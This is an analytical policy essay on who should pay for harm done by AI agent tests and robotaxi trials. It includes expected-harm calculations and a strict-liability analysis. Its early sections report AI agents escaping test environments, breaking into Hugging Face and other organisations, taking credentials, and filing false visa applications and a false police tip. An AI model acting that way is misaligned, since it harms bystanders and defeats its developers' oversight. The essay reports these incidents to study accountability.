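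The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It later said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Much of the expense was therefore for finding out what the agents had accessed, which a firm has to pay for even if they accessed little. The disclosure doesn't give the total cost. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity, which takes each of them a few minutes that nobody will bill to OpenAI.

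The incident did not affect customer data or interrupt any product, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's customers therefore avoided the losses that others bore, which is the gap in market pressure that Weil described.

OpenAI and the state of California disagree about how the company learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI says that a security alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents, that they linked the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, and that the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. On either account, Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It is a technical company with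 AI systems that watch for intruders, and a small clinic might have noticed nothing.

OpenAI could probably have prevented the break-in at modest cost. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning and flag anything suspicious, and it used them on many training runs but not on these tests. The company now estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so the July versions might have done worse. Still, the decision not to monitor these tests resembles the robotaxi company's decision about sensors, because much of the benefit of monitoring would have gone to outsiders.

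OpenAI also had warnings. An internal team saw agents gain unauthorised internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to more suspicious activity, but they decided that the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The company opened a security incident the next day, repaired the service and resumed the tests. These dates are consistent with OpenAI acting only once it was harmed itself, but they are equally consistent with its explanation that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what the other team had seen.

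### Smaller cases

After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched its own test records. It found that three Claude models had hacked outside organisations after the company mistakenly gave them internet access (Kelley, 2026, *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing*). The search covered 141,000 records and missed a fourth case from January, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others like it. In October the company disclosed that its models had also submitted false information to public bodies through ordinary channels. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, describe two of these incidents.

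| Who was affected | What happened | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Holders of four accounts on four online services (OpenAI) | Agents read two of the accounts and used the other two for their own purposes | OpenAI's review of the July incident |
| DSEwiki, a little-known German wiki (OpenAI) | Agents left about 18,000 posts | Outside researchers published a report |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Unauthorised access | Anthropic's search of its records |
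| A fourth organisation (Anthropic) | A model took credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information | Anthropic's wider search, about eight months later |
| US State Department (Anthropic) | 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed | Anthropic told the department |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | A false tip about an unsolved homicide | Police officials confirmed it in October |

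The developers do not appear to have paid anyone in the table. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the four services directly, which helps, but the owners still have to do the checking themselves. Most of these losses are a few hours of someone's time, such as a wiki volunteer deleting junk posts or a detective following up a false lead. Losses that small don't justify hiring a lawyer, so a developer could cause many of them without ever receiving a claim.

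Nobody knows how many such cases there have been. California says OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents but acknowledged more than 80 to state investigators. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of bad behaviour by agents. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits, 2026) lists an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, unauthorised access to an Australian government health database, and an agent that got past a paywall to read Georgia's vote counts.

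These figures can't be added or compared. An agent that misbehaves inside its test environment may count as an incident in one tally and not in another, and only some incidents affect bystanders. OpenAI has said that the field has no clear standard for reporting incidents. Until there is one, a company that searches harder for incidents will look more dangerous than one that doesn't.

### A request for $100 million of computing

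Hugging Face did not sue. In late July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the complete records of what the agents had done, so that researchers everywhere could study them, and for $100 million worth of computing power for the people who use Hugging Face to build cyber defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

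TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that Delangue wanted the $100 million as access to machines, not cash, and that the aim was to protect the whole field. This is closer to a fee spent on the people at risk than to damages, since the amount was not an estimate of what Hugging Face had lost. However, the amount also had no visible connection to the size of the risk.

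Some security researchers objected that the cause was a badly configured test environment and not a new kind of attack, which would weaken the case for an industry-wide response. The objection counts somewhat against the $100 million but not against a claim for Hugging Face's clean-up costs, because carelessness is the usual reason someone owes damages.

OpenAI did offer other help. In updates to its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that it was contributing to Hugging Face's review of the incident and had admitted the company to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. That access could spare Hugging Face a repeat of its trouble with safety filters. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and quoted passages from the agents' reasoning and messages. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had asked to investigate, published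 their own report the same day. These publications gave researchers part of what Delangue had asked for. No agreement on the computing seems to have followed.

Uber and Cruise both paid the people their cars had hit, or their families, who could have sued. Delangue had ruled out suing, the threat that normally produces a settlement, so OpenAI could offer as much or as little as it liked. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, has since agreed to buy his company, Hugging Face, for $12.9 billion, according to The Information's *Nvidia Agrees to Buy Open Source AI Platform Hugging Face*.

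### Suits by people the agents did not hack

On 29 September 2026 a New York nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's computers without permission, taking or using its data, and introducing malicious code. Since January another California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. According to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), CNBC called the suit apparently the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue AI.

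LASST had to show an injury of its own. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said LASST sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action, for what he called "structural reasons". One plausible reason is that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, does not want to sue a leading AI developer whose help it is accepting.

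The suit asks for an injunction and legal fees but no damages. Whitmer hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and its competitors to change how they develop models. LASST also had little choice, because it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff seek an injunction or the return of money the defendant took from it, but not damages. OpenAI took no money from LASST. The anti-hacking law provides for damages, but only to the owner or lessee of the computers or data, so Hugging Face could claim the cost of checking its systems, but LASST cannot claim it on Hugging Face's behalf.

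LASST wants what Calabresi and Melamed call a property rule, under which OpenAI's agents would have to stay out of other people's computers even if OpenAI were willing to pay for the damage. But the order it seeks would forbid OpenAI only from "knowingly" accessing systems without authorisation, and no employee appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. LASST argues that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind. If a court finds that they were neither, the word "knowingly" would let OpenAI avoid the injunction the next time an agent gets out. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court does not appear to have ruled on it yet.

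Two broader suits followed in November. On the 12th, the four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, again seeking only an injunction. On the 16th, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Bonta argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments. This extends the complaint beyond Hugging Face to every firm that now spends more on security because agents might get in.

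OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fact that other companies have the same problem is a good argument for a rule that covers all of them, but a weak argument against any one company paying its share of the costs.

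Unlike the nonprofits, California is also seeking money. It wants $2,500 for each proven violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000. That is less than half of what San Francisco charged Waymo in parking tickets over a year and a half. The total could be far higher if the court instead counted, for example, the number of people OpenAI misled about its safety practices. The state would also take any profits from the alleged violations, but these would be hard to calculate because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to sell. The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face, though the state has also asked for restitution of money that OpenAI obtained improperly.

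### The White House's demand

The State Department was among the bodies affected by the incidents Anthropic disclosed in October. On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that all AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and "remedy any and all harm". Officials described this duty as "not optional". The task force told Anthropic to provide remediation to the affected organisations and to any Americans harmed. Until then the administration had relied on voluntary arrangements.

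If companies followed it exactly, this would come close to strict liability. But the task force did not name a penalty for a company that stays silent, and Curi and colleagues noted that the enforcement mechanism was unclear. The task force also did not define remediation, so paying for the victim's forensic work might qualify, but so might sending an apology and a list of passwords to change. It is also doubtful that an American task force would press a company on behalf of a victim abroad, such as a German wiki.

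The demand for disclosure may matter more than the demand for payment, because in most of the cases above the developer held the only good evidence of whose agent was responsible. Reporting an incident exposes a company to subpoenas, lawsuits and bad press, while staying silent risks an unspecified penalty if someone finds out. Cruise faced a similar temptation to stay silent, but California could at least revoke its permits.

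### What the developers chose to pay and what the law made them pay

OpenAI has probably spent far more on its own response than Hugging Face spent on the clean-up. It locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also moved staff to safety work, built more isolated test environments and put more computing into monitoring. It described the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research" but published no figure. Some of this spending would have happened anyway, because OpenAI was also preparing for a more capable model called Astra, and because the agents had gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Anthropic chose to pay for a search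 of its 481 million records.

The costs the law has imposed so far are mostly legal work. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August, and California served its own on 30 September. OpenAI must also defend itself in court against LASST, the four nonprofits and the state of California. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that European rules may not cover the internal model that OpenAI blames for the break-in. No court or regulator is known to have ordered a developer to pay a bystander for any of these incidents.

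The voluntary costs may still deter carelessness. A company that has lost weeks of training to one escaped agent has a strong reason to prevent another. Cruise's suspension similarly cost GM more than the fines did. But the loss depends on how long the company decides to pause, a competitor that doesn't pause gains an advantage, and none of the money goes to the victim. Waymo must satisfy the DMV before its driverless cars can return to California's freeways, while OpenAI could restart its training run once it was satisfied with its own evidence.

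## Estimating the expected harm of a test

Before a test begins, anyone who sets a fee or decides how much insurance to require needs an estimate of the harm the test is likely to do. Neither the $100 million Delangue asked for nor the $2,500 per violation California is seeking came from such an estimate for OpenAI's tests. The calculation takes six steps.

1. Choose a unit of exposure that the developer can count and that grows with the danger.
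2. List the ways bystanders could be hurt, including those with no published figures.
3. Estimate how often each kind of harm happens per unit.
4. Put a sum of money on each.
5. Multiply each rate by its cost and by the number of units, and add up the results.
6. Work out how far off the total could be.

Steps 3 and 6 cause most of the trouble, because companies test systems whose rates nobody knows yet.

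### A million miles on public roads

A robotaxi company that plans to drive a million test miles can estimate the expected harm per mile. Miles are a convenient unit because companies already count them, and California requires monthly reports of the count. But a mile past a primary school is riskier for bystanders than a mile of empty freeway. The harms are deaths, injuries and damaged property, plus the smaller harms from cars that stall in traffic or in front of a fire engine.

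The company has no track record, so it is sensible to start by assuming that its car is as dangerous as the average vehicle on American roads. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, gives 1.19 deaths and 74 injuries per 100 million miles. At that rate, a million miles would cause 0.0119 deaths, or roughly a 1 in 84 chance of one death. The death rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026), and to 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The 2024 figures are more useful here because they come with injuries and property damage for the same year.

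American officials turn deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to slightly lower their own risk of death and is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The current official figure is $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department keeps up to date. Because the figure describes small risks spread over many people, it suits a road test in which each passer-by runs a tiny risk.

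Injuries are harder to price because they range from a sore neck to paralysis. *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries*, by the American nonprofit National Safety Council, puts the average cost at $1,167,000 for a disabling injury, $253,000 for a lesser but evident one and $138,000 for a possible one. These figures include lost quality of life. If we assume, plausibly, that 10 per cent of injuries are disabling, 30 per cent evident and 60 per cent possible, the average injury costs $275,400. The Council puts the cost of crashes in which nobody is hurt at $6,600 per damaged vehicle. Police reports for 2024 covered about 7.8 million such vehicles, or 2.37 per million miles driven.

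| Harm | Expected number in a million miles | Cost of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.0119 | $14,200,000 | $169,000 |
| Injuries | 0.735 | $275,400 | $202,000 |
| Vehicles damaged in crashes without injury | 2.37 | $6,600 | $16,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$387,000** |

The expected harm totals about 39 cents a mile, which is hundreds of times California's application fee per mile in the earlier example of a 100-car fleet.

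Injuries account for more of this total than deaths do, so the assumption about their severity matters. If only 5 per cent were disabling and the difference were counted as possible injuries, the total would drop by $38,000. The *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the federal truck regulator, instead prices each injury as a fraction of the value of a statistical life, from 0.003 for a minor injury to 0.593 for a critical one, or $43,000 to $8.4 million at the current value.

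A developer might propose using the National Safety Council's purely economic costs, but the Council warns against using these to judge future safety measures because they leave out people's wish to go on living. They cover wages, medical bills, administration and vehicle damage, and come to $2,050,000 for a death, compared with $14,393,000 when quality of life is included. Using the economic figure would cut the first line of the table to $24,000.

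Nearly everyone an empty test car hurts is a bystander, because it has no driver inside. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) guidance for grant applicants counts only about 10 per cent of the crash costs of cars and other light vehicles as external, and applying that percentage to the table would leave $39,000. The percentage is too low for an empty test car because it describes ordinary driving, where drivers already bear much of the cost of crashes through their own injuries and insurance.

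The table's first line is somewhat too high for a car with no one aboard, because the national death rate includes people who died driving alone into a tree, and the same crash in an empty car would kill nobody. People in another car are bystanders, so their deaths should still be counted. In a passage about floods and earthquakes, the same guidance also tells applicants to use the frequency of an event at the project's location rather than across a much wider area. For a test in downtown San Francisco, that means using the city's own crash rates, which reflect more pedestrians and slower traffic than the average American mile.

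The table's figure of 39 cents a mile can be checked against NHTSA's estimate that American crashes in 2019 caused nearly $1.4 trillion of harm, including lost quality of life. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so the harm was about 42 cents a mile, when the official value of a statistical life was $10.9 million. The table's figure is therefore probably low despite the tree problem. The most likely reason is that NHTSA's total included crashes that were never reported to the police. The National Safety Council estimates that 4.9 million people needed medical attention after crashes in 2024, about twice the number of injuries in NHTSA's count.

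### Why a clean test proves so little

After a million miles without a death, the company will want to replace the national average with its own record. That would put both the death rate and the price for the most serious harm at zero.

If a system kills r people per mile on average, and deaths are independent, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, the highest rate compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/n. For a million miles, this is 3 deaths per million miles, or 300 per 100 million, about 250 times the human rate. At $14.2 million each, three deaths cost $42.6 million, compared with the $169,000 in the table.

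A system ten times as deadly as the average American vehicle would still finish the test without a death about 89 per cent of the time. To show, at the same level of confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers, a system would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. That is 2,500 times California's 100,000 miles.

A single death would mislead regulators in the other direction. The company's record would show one death per million miles, 84 times the human rate, even though a system as safe as human drivers has about a 1 in 85 chance of killing someone in a test that long. Regulators who set the price from the record alone would charge almost every company too little and an unlucky few far too much.

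Less severe crashes are common enough that a million miles of testing can provide useful evidence about their rate. In 2024, American vehicles were in about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles. A million-mile test with no such crashes would put the upper bound on the system's rate at 3 per million miles, just low enough to show that it crashes no more often than average.

### Waymo's record

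The best evidence about driverless cars comes from Waymo, whose cars had covered 200 million miles without a driver by February 2026. Even if nobody had died in any crash over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. So even the largest fleet in the United States has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, though its record provides much better evidence about injuries and collisions.

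Kusano and colleagues, a team that includes Waymo researchers, compared Waymo's crashes over 7.1 million miles with published rates for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 80 per cent lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55 per cent lower for police-reported crashes. The team later extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, split the crashes into 11 types, and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

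The main objection is that the driverless and human crash rates come from different kinds of report. Under a federal order, companies that run driverless cars must report crashes that a human driver would often settle on the spot or ignore. Kusano and colleagues adjusted the human rates upwards for unreported crashes, and also adjusted for the type of vehicle and road. These adjustments are reasonable, but the size of the driverless cars' advantage depends on them. The comparison of police-reported crashes needs less adjustment and gives the smaller reduction.

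Insurance claims avoid part of this problem, because a claim exists only if somebody asked for money. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes how the comparison grew from 3.8 million miles to 25.3 million, across San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

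| Comparison group | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles, adjusted by zip code | 88% | 92% |
| Recent models with driver assistance | 86% | 90% |

Some of the advantage over all drivers could have come simply from new cars with automatic braking, but most of the advantage remained in the second row.

These numbers suit a scheme better than crash reports do, because a third-party claim puts a sum of money on a bystander's loss. But the 92 per cent rests on two injury claims, where the benchmark predicted about 26, so one or two more would change it noticeably. Claims can also arrive years after a crash. Matching drivers by zip code is crude, because a car insured in one district does much of its driving in others. And people file liability claims only when they think the other side was at fault, so the study leaves out people hurt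 in crashes that Waymo's cars contributed to without being to blame. Chen and Shladover (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise cars in San Francisco with Uber drivers, a group that is easier to defend because they work the same streets for the same purpose.

None of the objections is strong enough to explain reductions of this size, so Waymo probably does cause much less harm per mile than human drivers on the roads it knows well. If a 90 per cent reduction held for every line of the table, including deaths, a million Waymo miles would have an expected harm of about $39,000. But the same reduction can't be assumed for other companies, or for Waymo on unfamiliar kinds of road. Cruise held the same Californian permits as Waymo when its car dragged a woman along the street, and Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones despite its record on city streets.

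### Thin data

When an insurer has a little evidence about a new customer and a lot about similar ones, the standard actuarial method is to take a weighted average of the two and shift the weight towards the customer's own record as it grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* applies this method to driverless cars, using Waymo's published mileage as its measure of exposure.

Suppose a regulator presumes that an untested self-driving car injures people at twice the human rate, or 1.5 injuries per million miles, and gives this presumption the weight of two million miles of driving. In effect, the company starts with an imaginary record of three injuries in two million miles, and the regulator adds the company's real injuries and miles to it.

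| Real record so far | Estimated injuries per million miles | Expected cost of injuries per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | $413,000 |
| 1 million miles, no injuries | 1.0 | $275,000 |
| 1 million miles, 3 injuries | 2.0 | $551,000 |
| 10 million miles, 4 injuries | 0.58 | $161,000 |

The difference between the $413,000 at the start and the $202,000 for an average vehicle is a charge for uncertainty, which the company can reduce by driving safely. The same formula's estimate for deaths hardly changes. If the presumption is one death in 42 million miles, again twice the human rate, a million miles without a death lowers the estimate by about 2 per cent.

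A charge for expected harm can be correct on average even though most companies will pay for harm they never do. Suppose nine in ten new driving systems are as safe as human drivers and the tenth is eleven times as dangerous. The average new system is then twice as dangerous as a human driver, and nobody can tell which system is the dangerous one until the evidence comes in. The difficulty is that "nine in ten" is a guess. A regulator that overestimates the risk slows down systems that may save lives, and one that underestimates it leaves bystanders bearing risk that the company hasn't paid for. The regulator should therefore publish its presumption about the risk and the reasons for it, and should count evidence from test tracks and from miles with a safety driver towards changing it.

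A regulator can estimate the rate of fatal crashes sooner by counting less serious events, which happen more often. In 2024 there was one fatal crash for every 170 police-reported crashes, so a fleet with one police-reported crash per million miles might expect 0.006 fatal crashes over the same distance. The regulator could also use hard braking, if it knew how many hard stops there are for each crash. This method assumes that robotaxis have the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and there is evidence that they don't. In Waymo's data, the reduction relative to human drivers was larger for intersection crashes than for crashes overall, so other kinds make up a larger share of those that remain. If those other kinds are more or less deadly than average, the 170-to-1 ratio won't hold for robotaxis.

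Counting near misses as crashes also inflates the crash rate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided reported driverless car incidents by the 23.4 million autonomous miles that companies had reported in California, and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. This looks slightly better than the roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. But the incidents included near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and some happened outside California, while the mileage covered only California. The paper warns readers about both problems. It also shows why it matters to adjust for miles driven, since the number of incidents rose very slightly over time while the number per mile fell, although neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change.

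### When the average hides the danger

Consider two tests with invented figures.

- Test A has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 million loss, so its expected harm is $100,000.
- Test B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 billion loss, so its expected harm is also $100,000.

A regulator that looked only at expected harm would treat Test A and Test B alike, even though the company running Test A could probably pay for its accident, while an accident in Test B would probably leave the victims with most of the loss. Test B's estimate is also much less certain. Nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 chance by running a few tests, so the probability comes from someone's judgement. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $1 million, ten times the original estimate.

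A common remedy is to report the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases, known as the conditional value at risk, but it has limited value here. The figure is $1 million for Test A and only $2 million for Test B, because most of the worst 5 per cent of its cases involve no loss. A scheme should therefore state the largest plausible loss alongside the expected harm. Liability and fees can deal with the expected harm, but the largest loss determines how much money must be available and whether the test should go ahead.

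### The same steps for AI agents

The first problem with agents is choosing a unit to measure their activity. OpenAI's July incident involved about 700 agents over two and a half days, which could count as one test, 700 runs or up to 42,000 hours of agent activity. The choice can greatly change the incident rate. In its first search, Anthropic found unauthorised access to three organisations in 141,000 test records, or one in 47,000. Including the fourth organisation and the wider search of 481 million records makes the rate one in 120 million, more than 2,500 times lower, for mostly the same events. Many of the extra records presumably came from tests in which the model could not have reached an outside computer. A useful unit would exclude those tests, as a regulator would exclude miles driven on a closed track. Hours of agent activity with a live internet connection might work, but developers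 don't routinely publish that figure.

Data on losses is no easier to find. Hugging Face never published its total, and the owner of a wiki full of junk posts has no reason to work one out. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that generative AI fails three of the nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. Insurers don't know how often losses will happen, how large the largest could be, or what their customers are doing with AI. CSIS wants the federal government to build a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one to which pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes. That would help estimate the size of losses, but calculating their rate means dividing the number of incidents by how much agents ran, which developers would also have to report.

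The assumption that accidents happen one at a time also fails for agents, because a fault in a model can appear in every copy of it on the same day. CSIS warns that a single failure could cause thousands of losses at once.

Suppose a model runs at many firms, each of which loses $1,000 a year in ordinary mishaps. In any year there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a common fault, in which case each firm loses $101,000. Each firm's expected loss is $2,000 a year. If firms' losses were independent, the average across thousands of firms would be very close to that. But because the fault hits every firm in the same year, the standard deviation of the average stays near $10,000 however many firms there are. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which depends only on the probability of the common fault and on the difference between a firm's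 loss with and without it.

Xu and colleagues have made the most concrete attempt so far to price the risk of AI agents. They argue that the name of the model is a poor guide to risk, because the same model can be harmless at one company and ruinous at another. They instead assess a single run by a particular customer on a particular task, using the log of everything the agent did. A program sorts each action in the log into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money. It then scores the action on how hard it would be to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain its effects are, how late it comes in the run, and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. The score for how hard the action would be to undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file contributes nothing. Fixed rules combine the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of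 its insurance to give an expected claim.

On 25,000 simulated runs, a single flat price per product missed the expected claim by $17,700 on average, while a price based on each run's log missed it by $569. The flat price overcharged customers with little at stake by $17,000 to $20,000 a run. Xu and colleagues then used logs from 1,000 real runs of a coding agent, setting prices without data on one type of customer and then testing them on that type. The average error fell by 93 per cent for coding firms but only 69 per cent for financial firms, which had the largest losses and the fewest runs. Sending the riskiest 19 per cent of runs to a human reviewer lowered the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases by 72 per cent. A panel of AI reviewers had to review 51 per cent of runs to give the same protection.

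These results are weaker evidence about real losses than the dollar figures suggest. No insurer has a history of settled claims for AI agents, so the "true" losses in the experiment came from the researchers' own rules, with 31 public cases to set the scale. The $569 error mostly measures how well a price can reproduce those rules. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 labels, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this supports the labels and not the size of the losses. The underlying danger score was also only modestly accurate. Given two runs, it picked out the more dangerous one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 68 per cent for a trained neural network.

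The method has two larger gaps for anyone who wants to protect bystanders. It prices the customer's losses, using the value of the customer's own assets, and Hugging Face was not a customer in OpenAI's test. It also works only for agents with a fixed role and limited permissions, because otherwise there are no comparable runs to learn from. Xu and colleagues exclude open-ended exploration and agents that set themselves new goals, which a developer's test of a new model often involves.

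A regulator could still use the logs to count actions that affected a computer outside the test and were hard to undo, whether or not anyone complained. These actions are the agent equivalent of hard braking by a driver, and developers can already count them, unlike the losses.

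## Choosing the liability rule

The expected harm of a test affects a developer's decisions only if the developer has to pay for that harm, and liability is the oldest way to make developers pay. Designers of a liability scheme must decide whether a developer owes money for all the harm it causes or only for harm caused by carelessness, which of the companies behind a system owes the money, and what to do about a disaster that no company could pay for.

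### Negligence or strict liability

Either rule can make a company careful, but only strict liability makes it weigh how much of a risky activity to do. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed why with a simple model. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, imagines an injurer who chooses a level of care, x, and an amount of activity, y. Each unit of activity does expected harm l(x) to strangers, which falls as care rises. The activity is worth a(x, y) to the injurer after it has paid for the care. The gain to the injurer and the strangers together is then:

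a(x, y) − y × l(x)

Under strict liability the injurer pays y × l(x) in damages on average, so this expression is also the injurer's profit, and whatever is best for the injurer is best overall. Under negligence, an injurer who takes the required care pays no damages, so the second term drops out of its calculation. It still takes the care to avoid paying for the harm, but it expands the activity until one more unit is worth nothing to it, although even careful activity hurts people.

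Suppose a robotaxi company can put a second employee in each test car, the precaution Uber had dropped before the crash in Tempe. In this example, with invented figures, the second employee costs 20 cents a mile and cuts the expected harm to bystanders from 90 cents a mile to 40. The company hires the second employee under either liability rule, because spending the 20 cents saves it 50 cents in damages under strict liability and lets it avoid liability for the whole 90 under negligence.

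The rules differ in how far the company then drives. It learns a lot from its early miles and less from later ones, so each additional 100,000 miles brings it a smaller gain, after all its costs, than the last.

| Miles | Company's gain | Expected harm to bystanders | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| Second 100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
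| Third 100,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth 100,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | −$15,000 |
| Fifth 100,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | −$30,000 |
| Sixth 100,000 | −$5,000 | $40,000 | −$45,000 |

Under strict liability the company stops at 300,000 miles. Under negligence it drives 500,000, because it still gains $35,000 from the last 200,000. Those miles also cause $80,000 of expected harm, so society is $45,000 worse off, even though the company was never careless. The same thing happens once the company sells rides. In Shavell's example, taxi fares leave out the harm to pedestrians, so passengers take too many taxis.

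Shavell doubts that judges are competent to decide how many miles somebody ought to drive, though a court could in principle treat excessive driving as carelessness. Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if he ran someone over, a court would consider whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk. With AI agents, a court could readily consider whether OpenAI should have monitored its July tests, but it would struggle to decide whether 700 agents were too many.

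The same problem arises with every precaution that courts leave out of the standard of care. Shavell mentions research into safer technology, which a company has too little reason to fund under negligence because no court will blame it for a discovery it didn't make. This matters a great deal for AI because, as Weil points out, AI safety is an unsolved technical problem and even the best current practice may not be good enough. Under strict liability, the company has a reason to take any precaution worth its cost, including ones the court doesn't know about.

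These arguments are weaker for users. Shavell argues that diners who know the risk of food poisoning take it into account and eat out the right amount, even when the restaurant isn't liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, make the same distinction for AI. Developers and their customers can divide the risk by contract, but a developer has no contract with a bystander. A scheme can therefore rely on contracts and negligence for harm to users, and keep strict liability for harm to bystanders.

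### Objections to strict liability

Strict liability might make bystanders careless. A firm has less reason to change its default passwords if AI developers must pay for every server their agents break into. The usual remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer owes nothing if the victim took too little care. Victims then take care, but they still have no reason to cut back on the activity that exposes them to harm. In Shavell's model, pedestrians protected by this rule cross the road carefully but walk slightly too much, whereas drivers under a negligence rule drive carefully but too much.

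He proved that no liability rule can fix both problems, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss, and damages only move the loss from one side to the other. Strict liability is the better choice when the injurers' activity matters more than the victims'. This fits AI tests well, because a developer chooses when, where and how much to test, while bystanders are going about ordinary life, walking to the shops or keeping a server online. The defence should be narrow, because if any lapse in security defeated a claim, a developer's lawyers could find one at almost every small firm.

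Another worry is that strict liability would stifle useful work. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball lists technologies that developed with some protection from lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches and mobile phone towers. The list shows that American lawmakers have often seen liability as a threat to innovation, but not that these technologies would have failed without protection. Weil replies that if faster AI development is worth its risks, developers and their customers should be willing to pay for the harm and continue at much the same pace.

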